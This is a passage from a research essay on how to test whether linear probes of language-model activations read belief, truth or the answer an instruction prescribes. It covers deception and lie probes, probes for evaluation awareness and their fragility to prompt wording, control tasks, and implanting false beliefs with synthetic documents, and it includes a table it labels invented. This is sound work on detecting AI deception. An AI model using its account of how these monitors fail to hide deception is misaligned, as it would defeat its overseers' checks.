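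The counterpart of demand bounding is to test a pair of opposite cues. In one version of the prompt, a user hopes the answer will be "yes", and in the other she hopes for "no". Both versions should say that she hasn't seen the statement, because otherwise her hope could be evidence of whether it is true. If the probe's readings for the two versions differ by a large part of the usual gap between true and false statements, the probe is picking up what the user wants to hear.

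| Part of the design | Closest existing test | Still untried |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reading against truth evaluation | Poulis and colleagues, with five prompts | A frozen passive probe at the full stop after an evaluation request |
| Unrelated judgement | Poulis and colleagues, with prompts that asked nothing | A competing question |
| Answering falsely | Long and colleagues, with ordinary facts | Random answer letters for ordinary facts |
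| Persona | Von Klinski and colleagues | The same statements under an unrelated judgement |
| Instructions without statements | Jayabahu, with replies that stated no value | The same check on a truth probe |
| Opposite cues | Ying and colleagues, with experts backing either answer | Cues that carry no evidence |
| Frozen beside refitted probes | Jayabahu, with 15 wordings of one instruction | The same comparison across kinds of instruction |

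### Why one wording is not enough

A study of a different kind of probe shows most clearly why several wordings are needed. Some researchers probe a model's activations for evaluation awareness, meaning a sense that someone is testing it. They subtract the average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then measure how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that this score rises with model size, while Manek reported the opposite trend.

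Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked whether the choice of prompt could explain the disagreement. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of framings around the same task text. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Both published trends fall within this range.

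The correlation could change sign even when the announcement of a test stayed the same. With an announcement that described an oversight team watching the session, the correlation was +0.94 when the ordinary-use prompt described an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the result isn't only noise. When Noël split the test items in half, the trends from the 36 pairs on one half correlated at 0.78 with those on the other.

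The directions also changed with the pair of framings. Two directions from the same pair, fitted on different halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, and a single item was enough to recover almost the same direction. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37 across ten models. That average includes pairs that share one framing. Noël's breakdown of the variance implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share neither.

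To find out how much the score depends on the model, Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory deals with scores that depend on how they were measured. An exam mark, for example, depends on the student, the examiner and the questions. The theory divides the variance in marks among these sources and their combinations, then estimates how well the marks would rank students if the examiners and questions had been different. In Noël's study, the models are the students, the framings are the examiners and the test items are the questions.

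The models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. A much larger part came from different models responding differently to the same framing. With *k* pairs of framings and *n* blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$R(k,n) = \frac{1}{1 + a/k + b/n + c/(kn)}$$

Here *a* is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, divided by the variance between models. For *b*, the numerator is the variance from models responding differently to different test items, and for *c* it is the remaining variance. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

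Adding test items shrinks only the terms divided by *n*, so it doesn't change *a*/*k*. Noël's figures imply that *a* is about 47 and *b* about 3.5. One wording with unlimited items would therefore give a reliability of 1/(1 + 47), or about 0.02. Ten wordings with unlimited items would give 1/(1 + 4.7), or about 0.18. Unlimited wordings with the items Noël had would give 0.54, which is below the usual standard. About nine wordings would reach 0.8 if the models really differed as much as their published scores suggest.

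These estimates are rough because they come from only four models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In both families, the interaction between model and wording still accounted for more. Small technical choices also affected the results, and changing how a file encoded line breaks once reversed the sign of a main result. The main analysis of ten models took about six hours on a single graphics card.

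### What carries over to truth probes

Noël points out that researchers build truth directions with the same difference of means. In Noël's experiment, however, the two averages come from prompts with different wordings, so the wording creates the direction. A plain truth probe subtracts the average for false statements from the average for true ones under the same wording. Anything the wording adds to both averages cancels out, so the wording affects the direction only if it changes the difference between true and false statements.

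The result seems to carry over to the probes most similar to Noël's, which are deception probes fitted on an honest and a dishonest instruction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions explained about 70% of the variation in these probes' performance. On each of their ten test datasets, some pair of instructions beat the standard pair. On one dataset, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from the standard probe's 0.374 to 0.697.

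Wording may matter less for truth probes. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, differently worded requests to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried three versions of the follow-up question that their lie probe relies on. Median balanced accuracy, which weights lies and honest replies equally, was 0.82 for "Did you lie" and 0.79 for each of the other two, which asked about honesty and truthfulness. The best question varied by model, so there was some interaction of the kind Noël found, but it was small.

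A reasonable guess is that a truth probe depends more on the kind of instruction than on its wording. The crossed design could test this with a version of Noël's formula that compares statements instead of models. With *t* kinds of instruction and *k* wordings of each, the reliability of the ranking of statements is

$$R(t,k) = \frac{1}{1 + a/t + b/(tk)}$$

Here *a* is the variance in a statement's readings across kinds of instruction, divided by the variance between statements' average readings, and *b* is the same ratio for variance across wordings of an instruction. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, twenty wordings of one instruction give a reliability of 0.50, while four wordings of each of five instructions give 0.83 with the same number of prompts.

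The five kinds of instruction aren't a random sample of all the instructions a prompt could contain, so the formula is only a guide to planning. High reliability also doesn't show what the probe measures, since a probe for sentence length would probably be very reliable too.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They used an early language model called ELMo and fitted probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In their control task, every distinct word receives a random category and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing about language explains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its category. They defined selectivity as

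$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well.

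Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefited more from recognising individual words.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task doesn't resemble real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. The objection is fair if selectivity is meant to compare two equally difficult tasks, but it matters less if selectivity is used to check for memorisation.

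In the crossed design, the experimenter could give each planet and disease a random label that stays the same in every statement about it. She could then fit a control probe to predict these labels on some of the statements and test it on others about the same planets and diseases. If the control probe did nearly as well as the truth probe, the truth probe might only have learned which planets and diseases tend to appear in true statements. Testing on a field left out of the training removes this shortcut, which is one reason to fit on astronomy and test on medicine.

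Truth probes also need a control for prompt wording. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where an activation's position already predicts part of the result. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. An experimenter could similarly shuffle truth labels only among prompts with the same wording. The control probe could still use any link between wording and truth, so the gap between it and the main probe would show how much the statements themselves contribute.

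Noël adapted the idea to directions that involve no training on the test set. Manek computed directions by averaging the differences between paired prompts, so Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random, which removes the meaning but keeps everything else. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score counts a reversed ranking as a success and takes the best result from dozens of layers. Another is that the test was easy to solve from surface features, as a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

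But control tasks can't separate belief from stance. The prescribed answer is a real feature of the activations, not a random label, so a probe that reads it will work on new statements as well as a truth probe would. On Jayabahu's ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer give identical labels, so the two probes also have the same selectivity. Only prompts that make truth and the prescribed answer differ can separate them.

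### What the results would look like

The AUROCs in this table are invented for illustration. They show three possible results for the main probe, each from a different imaginary model, along with results for the refitted probes. The persona row covers only statements that the character gets wrong.

| Instruction | Frozen probe, model A | Frozen probe, model B | Frozen probe, model C | Refitted probes, all three models |
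|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth evaluation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Passive reading | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated judgement | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Answering falsely | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Persona | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

In model A, the probe ranks true statements higher than false ones whatever the model is doing. A probe that reads stored belief would do this, but so would one that tracks world truth or word association.

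In model B, the probe tracks the prescribed answer. It performs at chance when that answer is unrelated to truth, and its ranking reverses when the instruction or the character requires the wrong answer.

In model C, the probe reads a judging state. The probe works when the model has to determine whether a statement is true, including when it is told to answer falsely, because it needs the right answer to avoid giving it. The probe mostly stops working when the model isn't asked about truth, and its output reverses for the persona because the model then judges by the character's standard.

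Models A and C would get nearly the same scores in an experiment with only truth evaluation and instructions to lie. Much of the evidence for stable truth directions comes from comparisons like that, so the unrelated judgement may be the most useful condition to add. The refitted probes don't distinguish A from C, since they score at least 0.96 in every condition for all three models.

Real probes will probably read a mixture of belief and the prescribed answer. In the earlier example, the reading was a weighted sum of the two, r = αb + βq, with α = 1 and β = 2. Under an instruction to answer falsely, this probe has an AUROC of 0, as would a probe that reads only the prescribed answer. Under the unrelated judgement, q is "yes" or "no" equally often for true and false statements, so true statements get readings of 3 or −1 and false ones get 1 or −3. The true statement scores higher in three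 of the four possible pairings, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a probe that reads only the prescribed answer. The unrelated judgement can therefore reveal a belief signal that the instruction to answer falsely hides.

The experimenter should report the score for every wording, as Noël recommends. An average of 0.94 would mean much less if individual wordings ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample both the wordings and the statements.

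### Training a probe to ignore the prompt

The main objection to this approach applies to probes trained on several instructions at once. If the main probe fails under some instructions, the natural next step is to add them to its training data, with statements always labelled by whether they are true. The new probe may then give stable readings under every instruction. But training penalises any direction whose readings change with the prompt, so this stability may come from the experimenter's labels rather than from anything the model treats as a belief.

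A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that under instruction *j* the activation is h = t e_j, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the vectors e_j have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The model has no common truth signal at all. Yet a probe fitted on four instructions can use the sum of their vectors:

$$w = e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4$$

The probe's reading is w · h = t under each of the four instructions, so it looks stable. Under a fifth instruction, the reading is w · e₅ = 0 for every statement, so the AUROC is 0.5.

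Now suppose the activation also has a part common to all five instructions, so that h = t(g + e_j), with g perpendicular to all the e_j. A probe fitted on four instructions will normally give some weight to g, so it will rank true statements higher under the fifth instruction too. The experimenter should therefore fit the probe on four kinds of instruction, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each of the five. Testing on a new wording of an instruction used to fit the probe wouldn't be enough, because the new wording would probably share most of that instruction's own signal.

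Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, which saw no role-play in training, has passed a test of this kind. On Llama-3.3-70B, it averaged 0.976 across 15 characters when true and false replies both followed the character prompt, compared with 0.328 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe did worst with a wizard from Harry Potter (0.892) and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation (0.894). These results suggest that the model has a common signal. However, the orders to answer wrongly in the probe's training data are fairly similar to a prompt to play a character with false beliefs, because both make the false reply the expected one. An unrelated judgement would be a more demanding test.

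Each success on a new kind of instruction makes it less likely that the probe is only adding up separate signals, but no finite number of successes can rule that out, because there is always another kind to test. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape the probe.

Held-out instructions also can't separate belief from truth, because every label comes from a fact that the model gets right. To separate them, the experimenter can train the model on synthetic documents that implant false claims, such as the claim that a real drug treats a disease it has no effect on. She freezes the probe before implanting these claims and keeps them out of its training data. Even if the probe learned to ignore prompts during its training, it can't have learned to score the implanted claims as true.

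If the probe tracks stored belief, it should score the implanted claims above the facts they replaced under all five instructions, including the one that only asks whether a sentence is about medicine, so its AUROC for truth on these items should be close to 0. If the probe tracks actual truth, its AUROC should stay near 1. If the probe tracks the prescribed answer, it should score the implanted claims higher under truth evaluation, perform at chance under the unrelated judgement, and score the original facts higher when the model has to answer falsely. As with the baking example, a second model trained on documents that deny the claims would test for word association.

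Before drawing conclusions, the experimenter has to check that the frozen probe still works on unrelated facts, since the extra training may have moved the truth direction. If it doesn't, she can refit it on those facts in the new model, still leaving out the implanted claims. If the probe then works on everything else but still scores the implanted claims as false, either it reads something closer to world truth or the training never gave the model the belief. To tell which, she would have to test whether the model relies on the claims when it gives advice or makes plans.
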